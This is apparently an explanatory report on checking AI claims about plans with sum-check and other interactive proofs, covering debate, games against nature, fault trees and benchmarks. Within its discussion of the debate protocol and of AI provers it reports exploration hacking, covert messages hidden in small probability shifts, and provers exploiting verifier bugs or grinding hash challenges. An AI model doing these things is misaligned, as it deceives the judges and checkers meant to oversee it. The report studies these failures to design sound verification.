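Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only 0.1 and she gains little. A mistake that neither of them can find no longer makes Bob lose.

The main theorem shows that an honest Alice can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in the subclaims. It also shows that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. This Bob needs more computing power than Alice by a factor that includes 2^(3q), so q has to stay small. A second theorem shows that if training reaches a point where neither side can gain much by changing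 its strategy, with Bob adapting to Alice, then Alice answers almost all questions correctly.

The first part assumes that Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and that her argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. An honest Alice may lose if her argument is unstable, but a dishonest Alice still can't gain from the instability. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the earlier theorem caused by the definition of stability.

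Exact totals are a bad case for this method. A total is right if both of its parts are, so the parts' small chances of error add up and ρ is 2. After 60 halvings, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 2^−61, or about 4 × 10^−19, which is almost too small to detect in training.

The guarantee also differs from the sum-check protocol's because it concerns average rewards over many questions. It gives the debaters a reason to learn to answer correctly, but the judge can't use it to determine whether a particular claim is true. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists several open problems with the debate protocol, such as reducing the computation the estimator needs and letting the debaters make counterarguments again.

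### Criticism and alternatives

Most of the experiments cited in the 2025 paper use language models as both debaters and judges, and some found that debate led to more accurate judgments on standard sets of questions. These experiments can't establish that a capable opponent will always try to expose a false claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes one way this could fail, called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. If Bob did this, he might never learn to point to some kinds of false claims, and his silence would look like agreement.

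Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, raise the separate concern that a debater can win honestly and still use the debate to influence the judge's beliefs about something else. In the protocol for variable answers, the judge tolerates small errors in Alice's probabilities, up to 1/600 when K = 1. She can shift her figures slightly up or down to convey a hidden message, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that lean the same way over many rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work. In the halving protocol with exact totals, an honest Alice cannot do this because every split has only one correct answer.

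In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object to the assumption that the two systems have equal abilities and that one is truthful. They return to a single prover and look for conditions where the hidden-scenario argument doesn't apply.

If the black box is itself a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any point, the verifier needs to query it only once. But the guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power.

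The other condition is *robustness*, which means the result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the black box's answers change. The prover records every question and answer in the calculation. The verifier checks a few of them against the black box and uses an interactive proof to confirm that the record leads to the claimed result. In the most efficient version, which again assumes a prover with limited computing power, the number of lookups is proportional to 1/ε.

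If a verdict on a long contract would stay the same despite errors in 1% of the judgments behind it, a few hundred lookups might be enough, depending on the constants. But changing just one of 2^60 answers makes an exact total false, so ε would have to be below 1/2^60, and the number of lookups would again be about as large as the number of scenarios.

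## Can it check a worst case, a tail risk or the claim that no plan is cheaper?

A plan that always costs 20 and the three-risk plan have the same expected cost, but the three-risk plan usually costs 10 and occasionally costs 100. Anyone choosing between them would also want to know about the spread and the bad outcomes. Most claims about these are also about sums over scenarios, so the verifier can check them with a different polynomial. The claim that no other plan is cheaper is harder to check because it compares many sums at once.

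The eight scenarios of the three-risk plan lead to only four different costs:

| Cost | Weight (out of 32) | Probability of this cost or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 32/32 |
| 30 | 7 | 11/32 |
| 40 | 3 | 4/32 |
| 100 | 1 | 1/32 |

### Variance and conditional averages

The variance is the average of the squared cost minus the square of the average cost. The second part is 20² = 400. For the first part, the parties run the protocol on the polynomial

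(3 − 2x1)(3 − 2x3)(10 + 20x1 + 30x2x3 + 40x1x2x3)².

Its eight values add up to 23,200, and 23,200/32 is 725. The variance is therefore 725 − 400 = 325, and the standard deviation is about 18. Squaring the cost raises the degrees in the three variables to 3, 2 and 3, so the soundness error is at most 8/p. The prime p also has to be larger, because the total could be as high as 32 × 100² = 320,000.

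One run of the protocol can check both totals. The prover states them, and the verifier then draws a random number ρ. They run the protocol on the first polynomial plus ρ times the second. If either total is false, the combined total is false too, unless ρ is the one value at which the errors cancel.

An average *given* some event is a ratio of two sums. To find the expected cost if the first risk happens, multiply g by x1, which removes the scenarios where that risk doesn't happen. The remaining values add up to 310. The weights of the same scenarios add up to 8, so the conditional average is 310/8 = 38.75. This works just as well for events too rare to appear in a sample.

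### Tail probabilities and percentiles

The probability that the cost exceeds a limit t is the total weight of the scenarios that cost more than t. The polynomial needs a factor that is 1 in those scenarios and 0 in the others. In the three-risk plan, the cost exceeds 35 exactly when the second and third risks both happen, so the factor is x2x3. The values of (3 − 2x1)(3 − 2x3)x2x3 add up to 4, which gives a probability of 4/32, or 1/8. The average cost in those scenarios is (3 × 40 + 100)/4 = 55.

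In a larger plan, nobody can read off the factor so easily. With four possible costs, a polynomial of degree 3 in the cost itself could separate the high ones from the low ones. With costs of up to 10^9 cents, the degree could be nearly a billion. The usual solution is to compare binary digits. A cost of up to 127 has seven digits, c6 to c0, and 35 is 0100011. The cost exceeds 35 if c6 is 1, or if c5 is 1 and at least one of c4, c3 and c2 is 1 as well. As a polynomial, this is

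c6 + (1 − c6) · c5 · (1 − (1 − c4)(1 − c3)(1 − c2)).

As in the spreadsheet estimate, each digit becomes a separate variable. A budget that adds 20 items as 32-digit numbers needs 19 additions, which introduce about 1,200 extra variables.

The comparison can also make the prover's job much harder. If a budget is a sum of independent items, the verifier can compute its average and variance without the prover. But the probability that the budget exceeds a limit depends on how many combinations of items fit under the limit, and counting those is #P-complete. The difficulty disappears when the amounts are coarse. If there are 60 items, and all the amounts are whole thousands adding up to at most 10 million, there are only about 10,000 possible totals. The verifier can compute the probability of each total itself, adding one item at a time, in about 600,000 steps.

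Two tail probabilities are enough to confirm a percentile. The 90th percentile is the lowest cost that the plan has at least a 90% chance of not exceeding. For the three-risk plan it is 40, because the probability of a cost above 40 is 1/32, which is less than 10%, and the probability of a cost of 40 or more is 4/32, which is more than 10%.

### Worst cases

"No scenario costs more than 100" means that the number of scenarios above 100 is zero. The verifier can check that count by leaving the probabilities out of the sum. If the planner also names a scenario that costs exactly 100, the count and that scenario together show that 100 is the worst case.

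A worst case doesn't depend on probabilities, so a planner can't make it look better by understating how likely it is. The textbook section *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* suggests judging actions by their worst outcomes when no reliable probabilities are available. It warns against treating all outcomes as equally likely just because data are missing.

A count of p would also be 0 modulo p, so the prime normally has to exceed the number of scenarios. For 1,000 yes/no factors, it would need more than 1,000 binary digits. A smaller prime is enough if the claim is that no scenario exceeds the limit. The verifier draws a random number r_i for each variable and multiplies the polynomial by the product of the expressions r_i·x_i + (1 − r_i)(1 − x_i). The new total is the value, at a random point, of the multilinear extension of the function that marks scenarios above the limit. If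 there are no such scenarios, the extension is 0 everywhere. If there are any, it is 0 at a random point with probability at most n/p, which is about 1 in 2 quadrillion for p = 2^61 − 1 and 1,000 yes/no factors.

The prover doesn't save a comparable amount of work. It may have to do a full count to prove that the count is zero, even when everyone expects that answer, as with the formula "a and not a and F".

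### When there are many plans to compare

Suppose the planner can pay 5 for a backup that makes the second and third risks harmless. The expected cost is 20 without the backup and 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 with it, where the last 5 is the average cost of the first risk. The verifier runs the protocol twice to check that neither plan costs less than 20.

Thirty yes/no choices give about a billion plans. The claim "no plan in this set has an expected cost below X" involves a separate sum over scenarios for every plan, with each sum then compared with X. Because the comparison comes after the sum, the claim isn't a simple count over plans and scenarios together.

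If an approximate answer is enough, sampling can turn the claim that no plan is cheaper back into a count. If costs lie between 0 and 100, Hoeffding's bound gives 99% confidence that a single sample of 130,464 scenarios estimates the expected cost of every one of the 2^30 plans to within 1. The verifier draws the sample after the set of plans is fixed. The prover then shows that the number of plans averaging less than X − 1 on this sample is zero. If the check succeeds, no plan has a true expected cost below X − 2, apart from the 1% chance of a bad sample and the protocol's tiny soundness error.

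The formula adds up 130,464 costs, so it is long, but the prover has to compute the cost of only about 10^14 combinations of plan and scenario. For a plan with 60 risks, there are about 10^27 in all. *An Improved Exponential-Time Approximation Algorithm for Fully-Alternating Games Against Nature* (Drucker, 2020) describes an earlier sampling method by Michael Littman, Stephen Majercik and Toniann Pitassi that is also faster than brute force when there are relatively few distinct strategies to compare.

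### Games against nature

The planner may not have to decide about the backup in advance. Suppose it can wait to see whether the first risk happens. If it doesn't, going without the backup costs 13.75 on average and buying it costs 15. If it does, the averages are 38.75 and 35. The best strategy is to buy the backup only if the first risk happens, which costs

3/4 × 13.75 + 1/4 × 35 = 19.0625.

So "no plan costs less than 20" is true if the planner must decide at the start and false if it can wait.

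Christos Papadimitriou introduced *games against nature* in 1985 as a general model of such decisions. A player and Nature take turns. The player chooses its moves knowing everything that has happened so far, while Nature moves at random. At the end, a known function of all the moves gives the payoff. The value of the game is

max over w1, average over r1, max over w2, average over r2, …

where the w's are the player's moves and the r's are Nature's. For costs, "max" becomes "min".

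A strategy for such a game must specify a move for every possible history. With 30 yes/no choices alternating with 30 chance events, a strategy consists of 2^30 − 1 decisions, so there are 2^(2^30 − 1) strategies, a number with more than 300 million digits. The sampling method no longer saves work here, because Hoeffding's bound would require about 3.7 trillion scenarios to cover all the strategies at once, while the 30 chance events have only about a billion possible outcomes.

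Even a rough estimate is hard, for a deeper reason. Drucker points out that an interactive proof in which the verifier sends only random numbers is itself a game against nature. The prover chooses its messages, the verifier's random challenges are Nature's moves, and the payoff is 1 if the verifier accepts. The value of the game is 1 if the claim is true and close to 0 if it is false. Anyone who could quickly estimate the value of such games to within 0.1 could therefore decide every problem in PSPACE without a prover.

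In *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues prove a stronger result for one of Papadimitriou's examples. A traveler crosses a network whose links may fail after each step, with probabilities that depend on where the traveler is. The problem is to find the probability that the traveler arrives using the best strategy. For some constant c above 0, even estimating that probability within a factor of 2^(n^c) is PSPACE-hard, where n is the size of the input. Without the traveler's choices, this would be a network reliability problem, which is a counting problem.

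Drucker found a randomized algorithm that estimates the value of games with n alternating yes/no moves. It looks up 2^((1−δ)n) payoffs instead of all 2^n, but δ is tiny and the algorithm uses exponential memory. If the payoff function is a black box, no algorithm can do much better than 2^(n/2) lookups, because winning might require the player's n/2 moves to spell out a secret password. For games with a known formula, Drucker expected a similar limit based on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis was disproved in October 2026 along with the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which it implies.

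### Checking "for all" and "there exists"

Shamir's theorem says that claims about such games still have interactive proofs. The standard version of the protocol is Alexander Shen's. His three-page simplification appeared in 1992 in the same journal issue as Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, presents it for formulas that alternate between "for all" and "there exists". If p is the polynomial for the rest of the formula, then:

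- "for all x" becomes p(0) · p(1).
- "there exists x" becomes 1 − (1 − p(0))(1 − p(1)).

These are the usual replacements for "and" and "or", applied to p(0) and p(1).

Suppose a supplier may be late (a = 1), and the planner then decides whether to order from a second supplier (b = 1). The plan stays within budget if the planner orders exactly when the first supplier is late. The polynomial 1 − a − b + 2ab is 1 when a and b are equal and 0 when they differ. The claim is that for every a, some b keeps the plan within budget.

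At b = 0 and b = 1 the polynomial is 1 − a and a, so "there exists b" gives

1 − a(1 − a) = 1 − a + a².

The degree in a has risen from 1 to 2. Each "for all" or "there exists" multiplies two versions of the same polynomial, so it can double the degree in every remaining variable. Katz considers formulas with m clauses of three alternatives each, whose polynomials start with a degree of up to 3m. With 200 clauses and 60 variables, the degree could grow from 600 to about 3.5 × 10^20 when only the first variable is left.

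Shen's remedy is the same degree reduction that keeps circuits manageable. After every step, it replaces p, for each remaining variable x, with the straight line

(1 − x) · p(0) + x · p(1).

In the example, 1 − a + a² is 1 at both a = 0 and a = 1, so it becomes the constant 1.

The verifier works from the outside in, removing one operation per round:

1. *For all a.* The prover sends the reduced polynomial, 1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 multiply to 1. It draws the challenge a = 5, where the claimed value is 1.
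2. *Reduce a.* The prover sends the polynomial before reduction, 1 − a + a². The verifier checks that (1 − 5) × 1 + 5 × 1 = 1. It draws a new challenge, a = 3, where the polynomial is 7.
3. *There exists b.* With a = 3, the prover sends −2 + 5b, which is −2 at 0 and 3 at 1. The verifier checks that 1 − (1 + 2)(1 − 3) = 7. It draws b = 2, where the polynomial is 8.

Finally, the verifier puts a = 3 and b = 2 into the original polynomial and gets 1 − 3 − 2 + 12 = 8, so it accepts.

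If the planner had to decide before hearing from the supplier, the claim would be "there exists a b that works for every a", which is false. "For all a" gives b(1 − b), which reduces to 0. A prover defending this claim can't send the correct polynomial, 0, in the first round because the check would fail. It could send the polynomial b, which passes, but this agrees with the correct polynomial only at 0. For any other challenge, the prover must defend another false claim, as in the sum-check protocol.

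For n variables and m clauses, Katz's version takes n(n + 3)/2 rounds and has a soundness error of at most (3mn + n²)/p. With 60 variables, 200 clauses and p = 2^61 − 1, it takes 1,890 rounds and the error is at most about 1 in 58 trillion. The prime p doesn't have to exceed any count, because the final value is always 0 or 1.

The expression for "there exists" works only when its inputs are 0 or 1. If the planner has two options that each succeed with probability 1/2, its best chance of success is 1/2, but the expression gives 3/4. The calculation of the value of a game against nature therefore has to be rewritten as a formula with only "for all" and "there exists". A standard theorem makes this possible because the calculation takes little memory: a computer can go through the histories one at a time, keeping only the best value or running average so far at each move. The catalog entry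 *Class Description* credits Papadimitriou with observing that combining "for all" and "there exists" with chance still gives exactly PSPACE.

### What the prover has to do

The detour requires an enormous amount of computation. According to MIT's notes, if a calculation uses S digits of memory, the prover in Shamir's protocol needs at least 2^(S log S) steps. For a game with 60 moves and about 100 digits of memory per move, S is about 6,000, so the prover would need about 2^75,000 steps, compared with about 2^60 to go through the game directly.

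The GKR protocol is a better fit. The computation works backward from the payoffs, and each move adds a layer of comparisons or averages, made up of perhaps 20 layers of simple arithmetic on digits. For a game with 60 moves, that makes about 1,200 layers, which the verifier checks in roughly 170,000 short rounds. If each of the 2^60 histories takes the prover a thousand steps, a million machines doing a billion steps a second would take about two weeks.

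Either way, the prover has to solve the whole planning problem. Couillard and colleagues note that an exponential prover is unavoidable in general unless P = PSPACE, which nobody has ruled out. A proof that P ≠ NP would rule it out, but P versus NP was still open when Fortnow wrote about it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 3, 2026).

Proving the expected cost of a single plan takes far less computation. If a short rule determines the planner's choices, the expected cost is an ordinary sum over Nature's moves. In the game with 30 choices and 30 chance events, the sum has 2^30 terms, which a prover can handle in seconds if each term is quick to compute. But a proof that a plan costs 20 doesn't show that waiting would lower the cost to 19.0625. A critic who finds the better strategy can prove its cost the same way, which refutes the claim that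 no plan is cheaper.

The planner can sometimes prove a limit on how much a better strategy could save. No real strategy can have a lower expected cost than an imaginary planner who knows in advance which risks will happen. In the example, this imaginary planner buys the backup only when the second and third risks are both about to happen, and its expected cost is 10 + 5 + 5/8 = 15.625. When the best choice in hindsight is easy to compute, this bound is a single sum over scenarios, which the verifier can check with the ordinary protocol. If the real planner proves that its own strategy has an expected cost of 19.0625 and that no strategy can have an expected cost below 15.625, it has shown that no other strategy could save more than 3.4375.

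## Could an AI's claim about a plan be checked this way today?

An AI's claim about a plan could be checked this way today if the plan comes with a complete formula for its costs and probabilities, and some computer can work out the exact total. AI systems can already act as the prover, and a laptop can act as the verifier. But a search of preprints on December 6, 2026 found no one using sum-check on an AI's plan or forecast. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest work, a benchmark that tests AI systems as provers on artificial problems. How well a real attempt would work depends mostly on where the formula comes from.

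### A system described by a fault tree

Suppose an AI designs a backup power supply for a hospital and claims that the hospital will lose power in a given year with probability 0.0012475. Engineers describe such systems with fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of component failures bring the whole system down. Here the hospital loses power if the grid fails (G) and neither generator runs. Each generator can break down by itself (A and B), and contaminated fuel (F) stops both. As a formula, this is

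G and (A or F) and (B or F).

Say the four events are independent, with probabilities of 0.1 for G, 0.05 each for A and B, and 0.01 for F. Because F occurs twice, multiplying the probabilities of the three parts gives the wrong answer: 0.1 × 0.0595 × 0.0595 is about 0.00035, less than a third of the correct figure. A BDD that tests G first and then F, A and B avoids the mistake. It translates into the polynomial

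G · (F + (1 − F) · A · B),

which at these probabilities equals 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025) = 0.0012475.

With four events, the verifier can do this alone. A prover becomes useful for a large installation, which might have 1,000 basic events, 2,000 "and" and "or" gates, and a BDD with many millions of nodes. Engineers draw the tree and take the failure probabilities from test and maintenance records. The prover builds a BDD for every gate and uses them to answer the verifier's questions, as in Couillard and colleagues' program blic. The verifier starts from the claimed probability at the top of the tree and works down to the basic events, where it can check the last value itself.

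If the probabilities have six decimal places, the scaled total has about 6,000 digits. The prover can send that number in full, and the two parties can then run the protocol modulo a random 128-bit prime. In the worst case, this takes roughly two million short rounds, and the prover sends about 100 megabytes. The chance of accepting a wrong figure is below 1 in 10^31.

The attempt fails if the BDDs outgrow the prover's memory. It would also require programming blic to handle uneven odds, because it currently counts solutions, which amounts to giving every event even odds, and to use a prime longer than its current 61 binary digits. Neither change looks difficult. *iSMC* (2026) already extends the approach by adding interactive certification to a BDD-based model checker, a program that works out whether a system can ever reach a bad state.

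### An average over a billion listed scenarios

Suppose an insurance regulator publishes a fixed list of 2^30 scenarios, about a billion, and a program that calculates an insurer's loss in each one. An AI proposes a reinsurance plan and claims that the average loss over the list with this plan is X. The regulator has written everything the verifier needs, because the program calculates the losses and every scenario has the same weight, so there are no probabilities to dispute.

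The prover runs the program on every scenario. At a millisecond each, this takes 12.4 days on one processor or 18 minutes on a thousand. The prover must then prove the result, which takes considerably more computation than running the program. The GKR protocol can treat the billion runs as one very wide calculation and reduce the claim about their average, layer by layer, to a claim about the inputs.

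The last step is awkward because the inputs are a table with no formula behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs that someone trained a language model as stated, has the same problem. Its polynomial depends on the prover's own tables, so the verifier can't evaluate it unaided and is left with claims about the value of a table at some point. The paper concludes that sum-check only ever reduces a claim to a smaller one, which still has to be checked another way.

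The regulator's table is public, so the verifier can evaluate it. If each scenario consists of 16 eight-byte numbers, the bank fills 137 gigabytes. Reading it once and doing a few multiplications per number takes minutes, while running the program takes 12.4 days. A verifier without room for the bank could use a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that the regulator publishes once. The prover can then show that the value it gives for the random point matches the fingerprint, though the guarantee also depends on the cryptography being secure.

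This claim is the closest of the three to existing practice. According to Bitan and colleagues, sum-check and protocols derived from it already run in production systems for Ethereum and other blockchains. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to prove a billion runs of a complicated program. For many purposes, a random sample from the bank would be enough, unless the average depends on a handful of catastrophic scenarios.

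The pricing program could be a language model. *Sable* can tie a model's output to a particular set of weights. Its verifier checks the fingerprint of the weights before doing any heavy computation, and it recomputes the random values used to select each word fragment. The proof would still be valid if the model underestimated flood damage.

### A plan in the open world

Suppose an AI advises a city to merge two hospitals and claims that the expected cost over ten years is $40 million. The cost depends on which doctors leave, how patients travel, what the courts decide and many things nobody has listed. The protocol can't start because there is no formula for any of this, which leaves the prover nothing to sum and the verifier nothing to evaluate at the end. Chen and colleagues point out that the classical results on interactive proofs assume a computation with a precise mathematical definition.

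The AI can build a model with, say, 60 factors and claim that the expected cost *in the model* is $40 million. The protocol can check that claim if the prover can compute the sum. But the city cares about the expected cost in the real world, and it would be easy to report the model's figure as if it were the real one. Debate can bring in human judgment where there is no formula, but it depends on its own assumptions about the debaters.

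Two other methods for verifying AI-written plans can catch steps that won't work or would be dangerous, but they don't average costs over many possible futures. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) commits to a plan only if known facts, or sound conclusions from them, establish that every action's preconditions hold. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) applies the actions one by one to a copy of the world state and checks for anything unsafe. These methods too depend on someone describing the world correctly.

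### Wrong probabilities and missing harms

An accepted proof covers only the arithmetic. If the AI in the hospital example leaves contaminated fuel out of the fault tree, the probability of losing power comes to 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025. The verifier will accept this figure, even though it is a fifth of the correct one.

Doubtful probabilities are easier to deal with than missing harms. When the risks are independent, the expected cost changes along a straight line as any one probability changes. In the three-risk plan, the average cost is 13.75 if the first risk doesn't happen and 38.75 if it does. Once the prover has proved these two numbers, anyone can calculate the expected cost for any probability q of that risk:

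13.75 + 25q.

With q = 1/4, this gives 20, as before. If the alternative plan costs 25, the three-risk plan is cheaper as long as q is below 0.45. Whoever has to decide only needs to be confident that the true probability is below 0.45, even if they don't believe the AI's figure of 1/4.

The same idea works for several doubtful probabilities at once. If each lies in a known range, the expected cost is highest when each probability is at the top or bottom of its range. Ten doubtful probabilities give 1,024 such combinations, and the prover can go through them all.

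If a harm is missing from the list of factors, varying those factors won't reveal it. The best protection is for people who know the subject to read the list. This is practical because 2^60 scenarios come from a list of 60 factors, which fits on two pages.

### When the AI writes the formulas

In practice, people will want the AI to do the modeling as well. They will describe a plan in ordinary language and ask for the expected cost. The AI will then write the formula, compute the total and prove that the total is correct for that formula. The proof will pass verification even if the AI misunderstood the description.

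A contract might include the clause "The builder pays 400 if the supplier is late or the permit fails and the city has granted no extension." With a standing for a late supplier, b for a failed permit and c for an extension, an AI could read the clause as "(a or b) and not c", which is true in 3 of the 8 scenarios, or as "a or (b and not c)", which is true in 5. If all 8 scenarios are equally likely, the expected penalty is 150 under the first reading and 250 under the second. The verifier would accept 150 for the first formula and 250 for the second.

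*FinVerify* (2026), a system for checking the answers of AI financial agents, addresses a similar problem. Rerunning the agent's program shows that the answer follows from the program, but not that the agent chose the right formula or inputs. *FinVerify* therefore also recomputes results from accounting rules and compares the numbers with company filings where those exist, though a ten-year forecast has no filings to compare it with.

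AI systems can help check a translation. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, tested this on programming problems, each described in ordinary language. They took two solutions to each problem and put a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a given solution met the description, and it could question a stronger model, GPT-4o, that might be trying to mislead it. After training, the best protocols improved the small model's accuracy by around 11% over a version that had trained alone. Today's models are much stronger, but an average over test problems can't rule out a mistake in a particular formula. There also seem to be no published measurements of how often AI systems mistranslate cost models.

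The sum-check protocol can help here too. Two AI systems can translate the same description independently, and a prover can then show that the number of scenarios in which their formulas disagree is zero. If it isn't zero, the prover can name a scenario where they differ. For the contract, that would be one with a late supplier and an extension from the city. A person who has never seen either formula can say whether the builder should pay in that case. This doesn't help if both systems misread the clause in the same way, which is quite possible for systems that learned from similar data.

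### Believing a number without knowing why

Someone who watches the verifier accept an expected cost of 20 for the three-risk plan has very good reason to believe the number, if the prime is large enough. But the record of the exchange consists of polynomials such as 956 + 408X and challenges such as 5, 3 and 7. It doesn't show which risk matters most or what would make the plan cheaper.

Further questions can supply some of this, and each answer comes with its own proof, but someone has to think of the questions. The hospital's engineers could ask for the probability of losing power if the fuel is always clean. The prover would show that it is 0.00025. Contaminated fuel therefore accounts for about 80% of the danger, so a second fuel tank may be a better investment than a third generator.

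Without an explanation, it is also harder to notice what the model leaves out. An engineer who reads that "the hospital loses power only if both generators break down separately" may well ask whether they share a fuel tank, but nothing in the polynomial 956 + 408X would lead anyone to that question.

### Challenges without a live verifier

So far the verifier has been a live participant that draws each challenge after receiving the prover's message. If the prover is an AI agent with access to a computer, the verifier must also keep its random numbers somewhere the agent can't read them. Shu and colleagues run the verifier as a separate service, forbid the agent to look outside its own folder, and review the record of its actions afterward.

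A live exchange convinces only the party that took part in it. A company that wants to publish one proof for all its customers would use the Fiat-Shamir transformation, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986. The prover computes each challenge itself by applying a hash function to the claim and all the messages so far. The result looks random, and changing a single character of a message gives an entirely different challenge, so the prover can't learn the challenge before choosing a message to suit it. Anyone can recompute the hashes and repeat the verifier's checks.

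However, the prover can now try as often as it likes. It can invent a false polynomial, compute the challenge, and discard the polynomial unless it agrees with the honest one at that point. For degree 2 and p = 2^61 − 1, each attempt succeeds with probability at most 2/p, so it takes about 10^18 attempts. A million machines that each made a billion attempts a second would need about 19 minutes. The same prime was more than sufficient against a live verifier, because a cheating prover had only one attempt. With a 128-bit prime, those machines would need more than 10^15 years.

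The hash must also cover everything the prover could otherwise change later, which the six systems in OtterSec's report failed to ensure. Even careful programming may not be enough. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the hash-based version of a sound interactive protocol can accept false claims. A live verifier is the safer choice when the stakes are high and only one party needs convincing.

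### Trusting the checker

Nobody will do thousands of multiplications modulo a 128-bit prime by hand, so a person who relies on the protocol is relying on a verifier program. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. But real software can have bugs, and a prover that is good at programming might find them.

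The basic sum-check verifier is a good candidate for formal verification because it needs only a few dozen lines of code, but most of the risk lies in the code around it. *Sable's* verifier, for example, has to check the length and shape of every piece of data in a proof, and that every number is smaller than the prime, before it can use any of the data.

The existing machine-checked proofs mostly cover the protocol rather than a program that someone would run, and small differences between versions matter. The formal proof that Kim builds on uses an abstract notion of a polynomial's degree, and its verifier compares the degree of each message with that of the remaining polynomial. The textbook verifier checks the degree differently, so Kim also has to handle that version. For an AI's claim about a plan, the proof should cover the code that runs, including the part that turns the cost model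 into a polynomial, because an error there would have the same effect as a mistranslated contract.

### AI systems as provers

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed *self-proving models* in 2024. Such a model learns to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed, human-written verifier. Suppose you ask for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. The model could answer 53 and add that 53 = 212 − 159. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so none can be larger than 53.

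Here, soundness must hold against every prover, but the model only has to convince the verifier on most of the inputs it is likely to receive. Poor training therefore causes the verifier to reject answers, not to accept false ones. As Chen and colleagues note, the work is about computations that already have interactive proofs. It could be used to train a model to prove a claim about the hospital's fault tree, but it doesn't help with the merger.

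Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier learn as well. Besides the programming problems, they trained small networks to decide whether two graphs with about ten points each have the same structure. A verifier too weak to do this alone learned to pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for a matching point in the other. With one prover and several rounds of questions, it recognized matching graphs almost perfectly. But a verifier that learned its questions from examples has no proven bound on its errors. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety. They also point out that the training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

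*Trust but Verify* (2026) skips the training and uses ordinary language models as prover and verifier on expert questions. It acknowledges that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs don't carry over, and it uses the verifier's verdict only to decide when to withhold an answer.

The benchmark by Shu and colleagues is different because its verifiers are conventional programs with proven error bounds. Its 100 cases include 40 that require interaction. Seven of these are GKR proofs, which use sum-check at every layer. In another seven, the AI agent must compute a sum over at least 2^288 settings of yes/no variables and then defend it with the basic sum-check protocol. The chance of getting a wrong sum accepted is below 2^−50. The verifier relies on the protocol alone because it has no stored answer to compare with.

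One of these sums has 400 variables and therefore 2^400 terms. The variables are arranged in 25 rings of 16 to form a cylinder, and each interacts only with its neighbors. An agent that recognizes the cylinder can work through it one ring at a time, tracking the 2^16 = 65,536 possible states of a single ring. A supply chain in which each delay affects only the next few steps would have a similar structure.

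Each agent had ten minutes and one attempt per case. GPT-5.6-Sol passed 24 of the 40 interactive cases, Claude 5 Opus passed 18, and Kimi K3 passed 3. In three further runs, GPT-5.6-Sol passed an average of 21.

Many of the failures had little to do with mathematics. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Terra, made practical errors in 45% of its runs, such as sending a malformed message or losing track of the exchange. It passed 9 cases with the standard instructions and 14 when it was also given advice on keeping records and managing its time. With general hints about the mathematical method, it still passed only 9, but it passed 22 when Shu and colleagues told it how each problem was constructed and suggested a strategy.

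The benchmark also favors the prover more than real plans do. Shu and colleagues built each problem around a hidden structure that allows a fast solution, and kept the problem only if a strong model given that solution could finish in time. A cost model for a real business may have no such structure, and then even a perfect prover would have to work through the scenarios one by one.
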